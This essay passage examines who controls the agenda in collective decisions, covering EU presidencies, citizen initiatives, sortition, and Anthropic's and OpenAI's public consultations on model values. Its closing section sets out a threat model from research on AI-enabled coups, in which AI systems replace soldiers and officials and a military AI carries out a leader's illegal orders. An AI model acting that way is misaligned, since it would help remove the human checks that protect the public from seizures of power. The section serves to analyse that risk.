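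Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer (2003) had groups of five people play a version of the game and found that proposers took more than the others but less than the model predicts, perhaps because real proposers are less greedy or less sure of themselves. The prediction also depends on the assumption that members ignore the past. Baron and Ferejohn showed that if at least five patient members can punish each other for earlier proposals, almost any division is possible, including an equal one. If another member may offer an amendment before the vote, the proposer has to be more generous.

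### Many decisions or only one

Over many decisions, the proposer's advantage evens out. Suppose that the five members divide 100 equal sums, drawing a proposer at random for each. A member's average share then has about a 95 percent chance of being between roughly 16 and 24 percent. If they take turns by a fixed timetable, so that each proposes exactly 20 times, the range narrows to roughly 18 to 22 percent. Some variation remains because members still depend on luck to be chosen as partners.

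EU governments accept a biased chair for much the same reason. If a law that a state favours is delayed under one presidency, the state can usually take it up again under the next, and it will have its own turn in the chair. But the advantages of the chair even out only if there are many decisions of similar importance. The EU's long-term budget normally comes up once every seven years, or about twice in a full round of presidencies. Most states will not hold the chair when governments settle it, and they may wait decades for the advantage gained by the state that does.

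Because a fixed timetable shows who will preside next, a government can also delay such a rare decision until a friendlier chair arrives, or hurry it through before an unfriendly one does. Drawing the chair by lot on the day, as the Athenians eventually did, prevents this.

If the five members divide something only once, however, a random draw gives each the same chance of holding the advantage but leaves the advantage as large as before. One member keeps 3/5, and two get nothing and have no later round in which to recover.

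Adopting a list of admissible values just before a lock-in would be a decision of this kind. If one of five groups were chosen by lot to propose the list, and three votes were enough to adopt it, three groups could permanently exclude the values of the other two. Drawing lots would be better than letting the most powerful group appoint itself, since every group would have a chance to propose. But the number of votes required would matter more than how the proposer is chosen. Requiring four votes would leave out at most one group. Requiring all five would leave out none, but any group that preferred the status quo could then block a decision.

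## How AI developers have asked the public about their models' values

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand members of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic's participants could help set the agenda by proposing rules for one another to vote on, while OpenAI's ranked answers that the company had prepared. Both companies kept the final decision on their AI constitutions.

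### A thousand Americans propose rules

Anthropic has trained Claude, its family of models, with a method called Constitutional AI. An AI system compares pairs of answers against a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that fits better. Anthropic compiled its first principles itself from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public decision-making about technology, to get a set from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

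The researchers chose the question of what rules an AI chatbot should follow. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk submissions. They assumed the filter would not skew the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of a product is a much weaker condition than having talked about it in the past month, so the filter probably excluded many people who take little interest in AI but will still be affected by it.

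Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements as examples of suitable rules, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants generally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then screened the statements for admissibility and removed any that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

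Most of these grounds resemble the rules for UK e-petitions, but excluding statements as irrelevant gave the researchers more discretion. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but people now use AI agents that can send messages on their own. Whether a model should report a crime is now a practical question, and the 2023 vote offers no guidance on it.

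### How the consensus score worked

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote. Here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers gave each statement a score from 0 to 1 called group-aware consensus, which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other that agrees.

If 90 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 95 percent of the larger group but only 50 percent of the smaller one agree, it scores 0.475, even though nearly four in five participants support it. The formula protects the smaller group from being outvoted, much as a four-fifths requirement protects legislators from a proposer who would otherwise need only a bare majority.

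The cut-off was 0.723. A statement could reach it with just over 85 percent agreement in both groups, or with unanimous support in one and about 72 percent in the other. The researchers arrived at this figure by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They thought a text of similar length would be less likely to cause problems in training. The length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how much agreement the public's proposals needed. Fewer than half of the 275 statements met the cut-off.

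Some of the rejected statements had little support in any group, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others were rejected because they divided the groups. These included two of the researchers' own seed statements, one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and one that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

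The researchers had labelled eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, and seven of those have no counterpart in the final text. The seven concerned the common good, individual liberty, free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustice, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. The eighth, which opposed endorsing conspiracy theories, resembles a principle about misinformation in the final text.

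When users ask about omitted subjects such as free speech, the model's answers will depend on the rest of its training, so omitting these subjects does not make the model neutral on them. The developer controls that training, so its choices apply by default whenever the public fails to agree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

They also found little polarisation. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation could overcome partisan divides. I am more cautious, because it is easy to agree that an AI should be kind and honest. As they also note, people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. A vote on specific answers to questions about abortion or gun control would have tested the idea better.

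### What the public's principles changed

After merging similar statements, the researchers had a public constitution of 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity, showing all sides of a question, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's tended to list what it should avoid.

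Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories, especially on disability. It reflected the political opinions of both conservative and liberal Americans slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

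Individual answers showed that the wording of the principles mattered. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the other model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. But the public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed that principle may have meant only that an AI should not be threatening. Participants had no chance to see how their principles affected the model and correct them.

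Anthropic used only one clause from the exercise to train a deployed model, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's model cards describe a principle from this research that encourages respect for disability rights. This principle is a worthwhile addition and is consistent with the improvement in the bias test, but Anthropic alone decided which of the 75 principles to use.

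### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test their ideas for consulting the public. By February 2025, OpenAI reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had influenced some changes to the Model Spec. It published another study of about the same size that August.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of just over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different answers, with four possible answers to each. One prompt, which Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces, asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in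 Santorini.

Participants ranked the answers, gave their reasons and could write their own criteria for a good answer. They could not add a prompt or a fifth answer, so they could influence the agenda only through what they wrote. This design had an advantage over Anthropic's, because it is easier to judge a particular answer than to foresee the effects of a rule such as "be least scary". But the design also limited the study to situations OpenAI had thought of.

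To compare these preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI calculated the 80 percent agreement by comparing pairs of answers, a random ranking would already match a participant's on half the pairs on average. The reasoning model had also been trained on human preference data before it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec, as OpenAI partly acknowledges. The figure also covers only prompts OpenAI selected, so it doesn't measure agreement on subjects OpenAI left out.

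### From rankings to rules

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but could not work this way on a much larger survey.

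Nobody asked the participants whether the drafts expressed what they meant. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, and also considered its safety policies, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. It divided the proposals into clarifications of existing principles and changes to those principles, and said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules in the Spec. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

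OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives three of the results. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also summarises the announcement and is consistent with OwnYourAI's summary.

| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the subject | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
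| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more work on safeguards |

Many participants wanted tailored political messages, and OpenAI responded by clarifying that its models could write untailored ones. This resembles a Swiss counter-proposal, in which the authorities offer voters an alternative to a citizens' initiative, except that OpenAI's participants had no vote on either text. OpenAI also prohibits campaigns from using its products to create individualised or segmented messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one.

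The two exercises gave the public different parts of the agenda.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI |
| Who could add options? | The researchers, through seed statements, and participants | OpenAI |
| Who screened them? | The researchers, then the consensus score | OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model |
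| Who decided what changed? | Researchers for the test model, Anthropic for its products | OpenAI's internal review |

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale for such exercises, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. It measures how much decision-making power a company or government has handed over to a democratic process, such as an election, a citizens' assembly or an online consultation. A developer can be at different levels for different decisions, for instance by letting the public settle the rules for its models but not their release dates.

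| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The developer decides alone. |
| L1 | It informs the developer, who decides when to hold it and what to ask. |
| L2 | It produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. |
| L3 | It makes a binding decision within its remit, provided the decision is feasible. |
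| L4 | It is binding and starts automatically when a condition set in advance is met. |
| L5 | It also governs itself, through several bodies that check one another and decide when and how to hold further processes. |

For example, a developer could ask a citizens' panel how far an AI model may try to persuade people. At L1, the panel gives advice, which the developer can use or ignore. At L2, the panel writes the rules, and the developer must follow a set procedure to reject them. At L3, the developer cannot reject the rules unless they prove impossible to carry out, but it can still decline to hold another panel or choose a narrower question next time.

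The town in the school-budget example was at L3. Its vote was binding, but the superintendent got nearly everything she wanted because she chose what the town voted on. A developer at L3 could keep similar control by choosing a single text for the public to approve or reject.

At L4, the developer no longer chooses when to ask. It might have to hold a binding process before each new model release, even if the result is likely to be inconvenient. The developer still sets the condition and the subject beforehand, so it could commit to a vote on tone of voice and never hold one on surveillance. At L5, the public bodies can change the conditions too. They could decide that surveillance needs its own process, much as Dahl thought the people should be able to decide how matters get onto the agenda.

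Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions on individual posts, which is close to L4. Its advice on Meta's general policies is not binding, and Ovadya and colleagues place it at L1. They also note that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to represent the public, but they are also at L1. In 2023 and 2024, Meta used them to ask people in several countries about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users.

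Ovadya and colleagues say Collective Constitutional AI is arguably an example of L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for editing, accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's study came out after their paper, but it also fits L1. OpenAI chose the occasion and the prompts, and its reviewers could set proposals aside without published criteria.

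The scale places both exercises at L1, even though Anthropic's participants could add their own rules and OpenAI's could not. A developer could reach L3 and still write every option itself. The framework's separate measures of quality include whether the people who propose decisions are representative, which matters as much for agenda power as the level does.

A higher level is also not always better, because a binding result may be worse than advice if participants are badly informed or a lobby can manipulate the process. Ovadya and colleagues therefore look at the quality of the process, the developer's ability to carry out the result, and public trust before recommending a level. It is also unclear whether a developer could effectively bind itself at L3 or above.

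### How the companies write their texts in 2026

Neither company has moved the main text above L1. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote it with contributions from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, advised OpenAI's 2023 programme. She points out that Anthropic has the means to consult more widely. Within a week in 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

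OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, that dozens of people have written parts of it, and that staff from a range of departments approve the final version. Changes usually begin with public feedback, problems found in testing, revised safety policies or new products. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers and how they should respond to false premises.

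The public can read OpenAI's Model Spec and send feedback on it, which the company says has led to many changes. But OpenAI has no duty to reply, and a proposal gains no formal standing by attracting more supporters. The UK government, by contrast, responds to any petition that gets 10,000 signatures.

In August 2026 the Working Group on AI Constitutionalism, whose 13 members are scholars and practitioners including Landemore and Frazier, published a research agenda on what values models should have, who should choose them, how developers can train them into models, and what should happen when a model departs from them. The group left the specific questions under these four headings blank and invited others to submit them. It plans to publish essays on a selection of these questions, so it will still do some of the screening itself.

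Frazier argues that the decisive choices are about what to do when values conflict, and that a text settles little if it lists good values but leaves the hard cases to undisclosed procedures. This criticism applies less to OpenAI than he implies, because its Model Spec ranks instructions by whether they come from the company, a developer or a user, and discusses conflicts between values such as honesty and warmth. But OpenAI wrote the ranking, and the public has never voted on it.

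The working group also takes seriously the possibility that it is a mistake to look for one right set of values. On many contested questions, models might represent a range of reasonable positions and let users choose among them openly. OpenAI similarly hopes that personalisation will reduce the need for everyone to agree on a default. This would remove some decisions from the agenda, but somebody would still have to decide which positions are reasonable.

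### The case for internal review

OpenAI had good reasons not to adopt the survey results automatically. A participant who likes a political message written for her is judging one answer. Ranking four answers would not lead her to consider the danger, which arises when a campaign sends different messages to millions of people. People who approved of erotica were also not considering how to keep it away from children. OpenAI also has to judge whether a model can reliably identify what a user intends, which outsiders cannot easily test.

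However, the company had designed the survey to show people isolated answers, and it then cited their failure to consider wider effects as a reason for caution. A panel drawn by lot might well have rejected targeted persuasion too, after hearing evidence on it for several days. OpenAI recognises the problem and says future studies need more context and more time for deliberation.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for public decisions is strongest when a choice affects third parties, people cannot easily avoid its effects, and the stakes justify the cost. By that standard, political targeting is a better subject for a public decision than erotica for adults, because it can affect an election for people who have never used the product. Doubts about survey results are a reason to ask the public more carefully about such a subject rather than leave the decision to the company's staff.

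Speed is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for the behaviour it expects within the next three months, while Ostbelgien's parliament took 16 months to deal with the recommendations of a single citizens' assembly. No public body working at that pace could approve every update, and most updates are too minor to need approval. A slower process could still settle the few rules that users cannot override, which the company should not change every three months anyway.

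Frazier concedes that publishing too much detail about training could help people get around a model's safeguards. That is an argument for keeping some methods secret, but not the values themselves, which both companies already publish.

Developers could give up some agenda power without giving up their veto. They could promise to respond publicly, with reasons, to any proposal that gets enough support, as the European Commission does. OpenAI gave reasons for its decisions in 2025, so the extra burden would be modest. The main difference is that outsiders would choose the subject.

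### A global consultation run by the labs

In the magazine *Noema*, Landemore makes the much more ambitious proposal that the companies with the most widely used AI models ask people everywhere what they want from the technology, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report that around a billion people use their assistants every month, and no government has direct contact with that many people.

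Landemore's plan has three stages. AI models would first collect and summarise people's answers, producing a draft global constitution for AI within months and recording where regions disagree. Participants would then discuss the draft online, with AI systems as moderators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a global assembly convened by the United Nations could ratify, amend or replace the text. No court could enforce the constitution, but Landemore expects it to gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners could cite it.

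The plan's best feature is its open questions, which would let people raise subjects that no developer had thought of. Neither OpenAI's prompts nor a yes-or-no vote on a finished text would allow that. But someone would have to summarize hundreds of millions of answers, and they could leave things out without anyone noticing. In the Anthropic exercise, other researchers could at least check the votes, because the team published its data.

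Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. She suggests having several models debate the draft to record their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all the models. People who don't use the assistants would also be left out of the first stage.

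The later stages could correct these faults if they took place. Landemore designed the plan so that the early draft would be usable even if time ran out, and she expects the slower stages to replace it before anyone treats it as final. But those stages would depend on governments for money and official standing. If governments didn't provide that support, or the global assembly could not agree, the draft written by the companies' own models would stay in force.

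## How small a group can reach the agenda, and who can stop it

Under Landemore's plan, anyone could raise a subject without collecting signatures, but the companies' models would select which answers reached the draft. Most other channels require more support at the start, and they differ widely in who can reject a proposal.

| Channel | Who may propose | Support required | Who screens, and on what grounds | What the authority must then do | Who can abolish the channel |
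|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss popular initiative | 7 to 27 voters | 100,000 voters in 18 months | Parliament: form, single subject, mandatory international law | Hold a binding vote | Voters and cantons, by amending the constitution |
| Californian initiative | Any voter, with company funding allowed | 546,651 voters in 180 days (2026) | Courts: limits in the state constitution | Hold a binding vote | Voters, by amending the state constitution |
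| European Citizens' Initiative | Seven organisers from seven states | A million citizens in 12 months, with minimums in seven states | Commission, subject to the courts: its powers, abuse, Union values | Reply with reasons | All member states, by changing the treaties |
| UK e-petition | Any citizen or resident | 10,000 for a reply, 100,000 for a possible debate | Parliamentary staff: duplication, clarity, responsibility, legality | Reply, and consider a debate | The House of Commons and the government |
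| Athenian Council of 500 | Any citizen | The Council's agreement or an order from the Assembly | The Council, at its discretion; juries afterwards | Put the matter to the Assembly | The Assembly |
| Ostbelgien Citizens' Council | Any resident | Consensus or two thirds of the Council | The Council: human rights, regional powers, breadth of interest | Debate the recommendations and explain any refusal | Parliament, by ordinary law |
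| Brussels citizens' panel | Residents or members of parliament | 1,000 signatures for residents | Parliament's Extended Bureau | Hold a panel and follow it up in committee | Parliament, by changing its own rules |
| EU Council presidency | Each government in turn | None | The presiding government, by its own priorities | Nothing; ministers may amend or reject | All member states, by changing the treaties |
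| Anthropic's 2023 consultation | About 1,000 invited Americans | Broad agreement in both opinion groups | Researchers: duplication, relevance, clarity, hateful content | Nothing | Anthropic |

### What a signature threshold demands

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Der Bund kurz erklärt* (2026) puts the country's population at about 9.1 million. Roughly 5.6 million of those people can vote, and only they can sign an initiative. The threshold of 100,000 signatures is therefore about 1.1 percent of residents but 1.8 percent of eligible signers.

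The European Commission (2025) counted nearly 360 million eligible voters at the 2024 European election, while Eunews had estimated 373 million before the vote. A million signatures is 0.28 percent of the first figure and 0.27 percent of the second. The Swiss threshold is more than six times as high relative to the electorate. The difference seems reasonable, since Swiss committees get a binding vote and European organisers only get an answer.

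The European minimums for individual countries are harder to reach in small states. Eurostat (2024) estimated that Germany had 65.1 million eligible voters and Malta 0.4 million. To reach the minimum, organisers need signatures from about one in 940 voters in Germany and one in 93 in Malta. Each country's minimum also depends on the total size of the European Parliament. When the Parliament grew from 705 to 720 members, Malta's minimum rose from 4,230 to 4,320, even though it still had six seats (European Citizens' Initiative, *New minimum numbers of valid signatures per Member State*, 2024).

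A view held by 1 percent of the Swiss electorate has about 56,000 supporters. Even if they all signed, they would need another 44,000 signatures from people who don't share the view but are willing to let the country vote on it. Across the EU, 1 percent is about 3.6 million people, and a campaign would need signatures from 28 percent of them. A union or a party can find that many supporters far more easily than a scattered group can. Even a view that 30 percent of people hold may never receive a signature if nobody organises its supporters.

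How supporters are collected can matter as much as how many are required. Aachen, a German city near Ostbelgien, adopted a similar model in 2022. Stadt Aachen reports that residents submitted 61 subjects for the second assembly, and 33 received the required 125 supporters. In Ostbelgien, groups of residents rarely reached 100. Aachen has about three times as many inhabitants, which helps, but it also let individuals submit a subject online first and find supporters afterwards. Under Ostbelgien's original law, a proposal had to include every supporter's name, address and signature, according to Clarenne.

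### Being drawn and being outvoted

An unorganised group can still get a member onto a council drawn by lot. If a share *p* of the population holds a view, the probability that a randomly drawn member does not hold it is 1 − *p*. The probability that none of a council's *n* members holds it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of people hold a view, the chance that a randomly selected council includes at least one of them is about 21 percent with 24 members, the size of Ostbelgien's council, and 99 percent with 500, the size of the Athenian one. A 95 percent chance would require 299 members.

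Regular turnover makes a small council more likely to include someone who holds the view. Velghe and colleagues report that a third of Ostbelgien's Council changes after each assembly, so eight new people join each time. Over the five assemblies of a parliamentary term, up to 64 people would serve, and the chance that at least one of them holds the view rises to about 47 percent. But that person might join only after the Council had chosen most of the subjects.

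The formula also assumes that everyone drawn agrees to serve. *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen* reports that the city invited 3,500 residents, of whom 367 were interested and 56 received seats. If the 1 percent who hold the view accept half as often as everyone else, they make up about 0.5 percent of those willing to serve. The chance that at least one of them gets a seat then falls to 11 percent on a council of 24 and 92 percent on a council of 500.

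If a majority of the council must approve each subject, one member can raise a subject but cannot put it on the agenda alone. A larger council is more likely to include someone from a minority, but it is also more likely to outvote that minority. For example, if 40 percent of the population wants a subject on the agenda and members don't change their minds after they are selected, supporters have about an 11 percent chance of holding at least 13 of 24 seats and almost no chance of holding at least 251 of 500.

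Ostbelgien's two-thirds rule requires 16 votes when all 24 members are present. A subject that 60 percent of the population wants would start with at least 16 supporters in only about a third of random draws. Clarenne notes that at least two thirds of the members must be present to settle an assembly's question. If only 16 attend, 11 can decide it and six can block it.

One well-informed person may change the other members' minds, but a little-known group would be unwise to rely on that. A council could protect minorities better by letting a few members add a subject without the consent of the rest. If any three of 24 members could do so, a view held by 10 percent of people would have enough supporters on the council in about 44 percent of draws.

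A group's size makes no difference under rotation. Each government chairs the Council of the EU once every 13.5 years, and a 28th member state would lengthen this to 14 years. Germany has more than a sixth of the EU's voters and Malta about a tenth of a percent, yet each presides for one twenty-seventh of the time. Catalonia has many more inhabitants than Malta but no turn of its own, because it is not a member state. People with the 1 percent view chair the Council only if they govern a member state.

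So signatures favour groups that are organised, the lot favours views that many people hold, and rotation favours whoever already has a recognised place.

### Who belongs

For any of these routes to work, somebody must first decide who may sign, enter the draw or take a turn. Roughly 3.5 million Swiss residents, mainly foreigners and people under 18, cannot sign an initiative. Ostbelgien includes foreign residents and 16-year-olds in its draw.

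Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs to the group that decides. A vote cannot settle it from the start, because somebody must first decide who may vote. In practice, existing members decide whether to admit others, as Swiss men did when they rejected women's suffrage in 1959. The EU's member states must all agree before another country can join and take its turn in the rotating Council presidency.

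The admissibility test raises the same difficulty, because a citizens' proposal to change the test would first have to pass it. Dahl's requirement that the people have final control of the agenda therefore depends on two earlier decisions, about who the people are and what they may propose. Later generations can revise both decisions, but only through procedures they did not design.

### Legality and importance

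Admissibility tests differ in how broad they are and in whether the person applying them has a stake in the result. The safest arrangement seems to be a court that applies narrow legal grounds. Judges usually lose nothing if a proposal goes ahead, they have to give reasons, and organisers can study earlier rulings before they write a text. The EU courts overruled the Commission on Stop TTIP and Minority SafePack, which shows that review can put a blocked proposal back on the agenda.

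In June 2024 California's Supreme Court removed a business-backed tax initiative from the ballot after the governor and the legislature challenged it. The judges ruled that it would have changed the basic structure of government, which an initiative may not do. The ruling pleased the politicians whose power the measure would have limited, but they had to persuade a court. If they had been able to apply a broader test themselves, they could have blocked the measure by calling it unwise.

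Courts are slow gatekeepers, as the organisers of Stop TTIP found, though a short deadline for rulings would reduce this problem. Narrow grounds for rejecting proposals also let through some that harm a minority, such as the Swiss minaret ban.

At the other extreme, an official body may judge whether a subject deserves attention. The German city of Lüneburg decided in 2024 to hold a citizens' jury every year on subjects that residents propose. According to *Utilising the potential of urban society* (2024), an advisory council will check whether each proposal is complete and within the city's responsibilities, and rate its importance and impact. Rating importance goes beyond checking whether the city can deal with a subject, because it involves judging what the agenda should contain. If the ratings determine which subject goes forward, the advisory council will be setting the agenda.

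Ostbelgien uses both kinds of test. Besides the legal conditions, the rules in the *Themenaufruf* (call for subjects) of the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft include three preferences. A subject should affect as many residents as possible, concern more than one municipality, and be a problem with several possible solutions rather than a yes-or-no question. Taken literally, the first preference would rank the schooling of deaf children below almost any proposal about roads.

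These preferences do less harm when Ostbelgien's Council applies them than when elected politicians use them to decide what citizens may ask parliament to discuss. The Council is drawn by lot, so it has no governing majority to protect. It also has the job of choosing among subjects, which requires some view of what matters.

The range of grounds for rejecting a proposal probably matters more than who applies them. Nobody can appeal to a court against the Swiss parliament's decisions on admissibility, yet parliament has fully invalidated only four initiatives. An impartial body that can reject anything it considers unimportant has much more control over the agenda. A sensible rule would let officials exclude proposals only on stated legal grounds, subject to court review, and use importance only to decide the order of the rest.

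### Who can close the channel

Swiss and Californian voters must consent before anyone can abolish their right of initiative, so the politicians most likely to dislike their proposals cannot remove it on their own. The EU's treaties prevent the Commission from abolishing the European citizens' initiative, but the member states could together abolish it by amending the treaties.

Channels that use sortition are more fragile, because a parliamentary majority can usually close them. A paper on a permanent system of citizens' deliberation, published by Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026), recommends a legal framework that would survive a change of government. It also recommends making the system independent of both the legislature and the executive, perhaps under a permanent citizens' council that would propose subjects.

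Brussels offers less protection than Ostbelgien because its parliament set up the panels through its own rules of procedure. Clarenne quotes Belgium's Council of State, which holds that a duty in such rules is an order the assembly gives itself and can withdraw. But he sees an advantage in using these rules, since they avoid the constitutional doubts about Ostbelgien's law. Until the constitution is amended, a parliament can make a firmer commitment only by accepting that a court might question it.

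### Alternatives and stages

Combining signatures, random selection and rotation helps most when a subject that fails by one route can try another. If a subject has a 30 percent chance of reaching the agenda by each of three independent routes, its chance of reaching it by at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. But a proposal that must pass four stages in a row, with an 80 percent chance at each, has only about a 41 percent chance of passing them all.

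Approval stages are rarely independent in practice, because politicians who approve a subject at the start are more likely to accept the result. Later stages therefore stop fewer proposals than they would if the stages were independent. They still take time, and they give the same politicians a chance to change their minds.

Bouricius's petition would be an alternative route in this sense. Ostbelgien has no such route, because residents, party groups and the government all send their suggestions to the same Council.

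Citizens can also use a petition to propose a subject for a panel that includes residents drawn by lot. In late 2025 the Extended Bureau of the Brussels parliament admitted two proposals, on cleanliness and on mobility, after each had collected 1,000 signatures, less than 0.1% of the region's population. According to G1000's *Brussels Parliament Approves Citizens’ Panels on Cleanliness and Mobility*, parliament would convene 45 residents drawn by lot and 15 of its own members for four or five days on cleanliness in early 2026, and settle the procedure for mobility afterwards.

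As in Bouricius's scheme, the people who chose the subject did not write the proposals for addressing it. A company could pay to collect 1,000 signatures, but it would then have to convince a panel it had not picked.

But parliament controls or takes part in every stage after the signatures are collected. Its Bureau decides whether a proposal is admissible, its members hold a quarter of the seats on the panel, and its committee decides what to do with the recommendations. A subject that embarrasses the parliamentary majority could fail at any of these stages. The Bureau's role is the easiest to reassign. A court or an ombudsperson could judge admissibility on published legal grounds within a few weeks. Parliament would still be free to reject the recommendations.

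The politicians' seats are more useful, because members of parliament who have spent several days with the evidence can warn the residents about a proposal that the committee would reject, and can defend the result there afterwards. They may also dominate the discussion, since they are used to public speaking. Brussels could reduce that risk by letting the 45 residents vote separately and publishing both results, so that anyone could see where the two groups disagreed.

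## Whether such designs could bind whoever controls advanced AI

Publishing the residents' votes separately would put pressure on the Brussels parliament because its members face elections. Whoever controls the most capable AI systems might not have to face elections, so it matters why governments give way to citizens.

Swiss voters have accepted 26 initiatives, most of them against the government's advice, and the authorities keep holding the votes. One reason is the courts. In 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled a 2016 national vote on the taxation of married couples because the government had told voters that the extra tax affected 80,000 two-income couples, when it affected more than 450,000. Another reason is that officials in some 2,000 communes run the polling stations, and a government that wanted to cancel or falsify a vote would need their help. Voters also elect parliament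 every four years. Several parties share the government, so any party that lost from a cancelled vote would have ministers and members ready to resist.

These pressures work less well after the vote, as the 2016 immigration law without quotas shows. They also depend on people doing their jobs. A court ruling changes nothing unless officials obey it and, as a last resort, police enforce it.

### A ruler who needs nobody

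Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems and robots could do all of this work, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. The Four Hundred lost power in Athens partly because the fleet's crews refused to accept their rule, a check that a fleet without crews could not have provided.

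Judges could still rule against such a leader, but a military AI system might carry out the leader's illegal orders. Forethought describes a plausible system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. AI systems would also take over the work of any officials who resigned in protest, and strikes would no longer stop the economy. A leader who lost an election could stay in power by refusing to leave.

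Rivals would probably be the longest-lasting check, because another developer or state with comparable AI could still resist. Forethought expects fewer rivals as training costs rise, governments centralise development, and AI systems take over AI research. The first project to automate its research could pull far ahead. Its leader would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

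All this assumes AI much more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought offers an explanation, but it applies fully only once the controller no longer needs people. Until then, the controller depends on engineers, chip makers and power stations.

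That dependence could shrink long before it disappears. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post about an Anthropic model the company considered too dangerous to release publicly, argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that features helpful to authoritarian rule, such as centralised data and gaps in oversight, do not require especially advanced or accurate AI.

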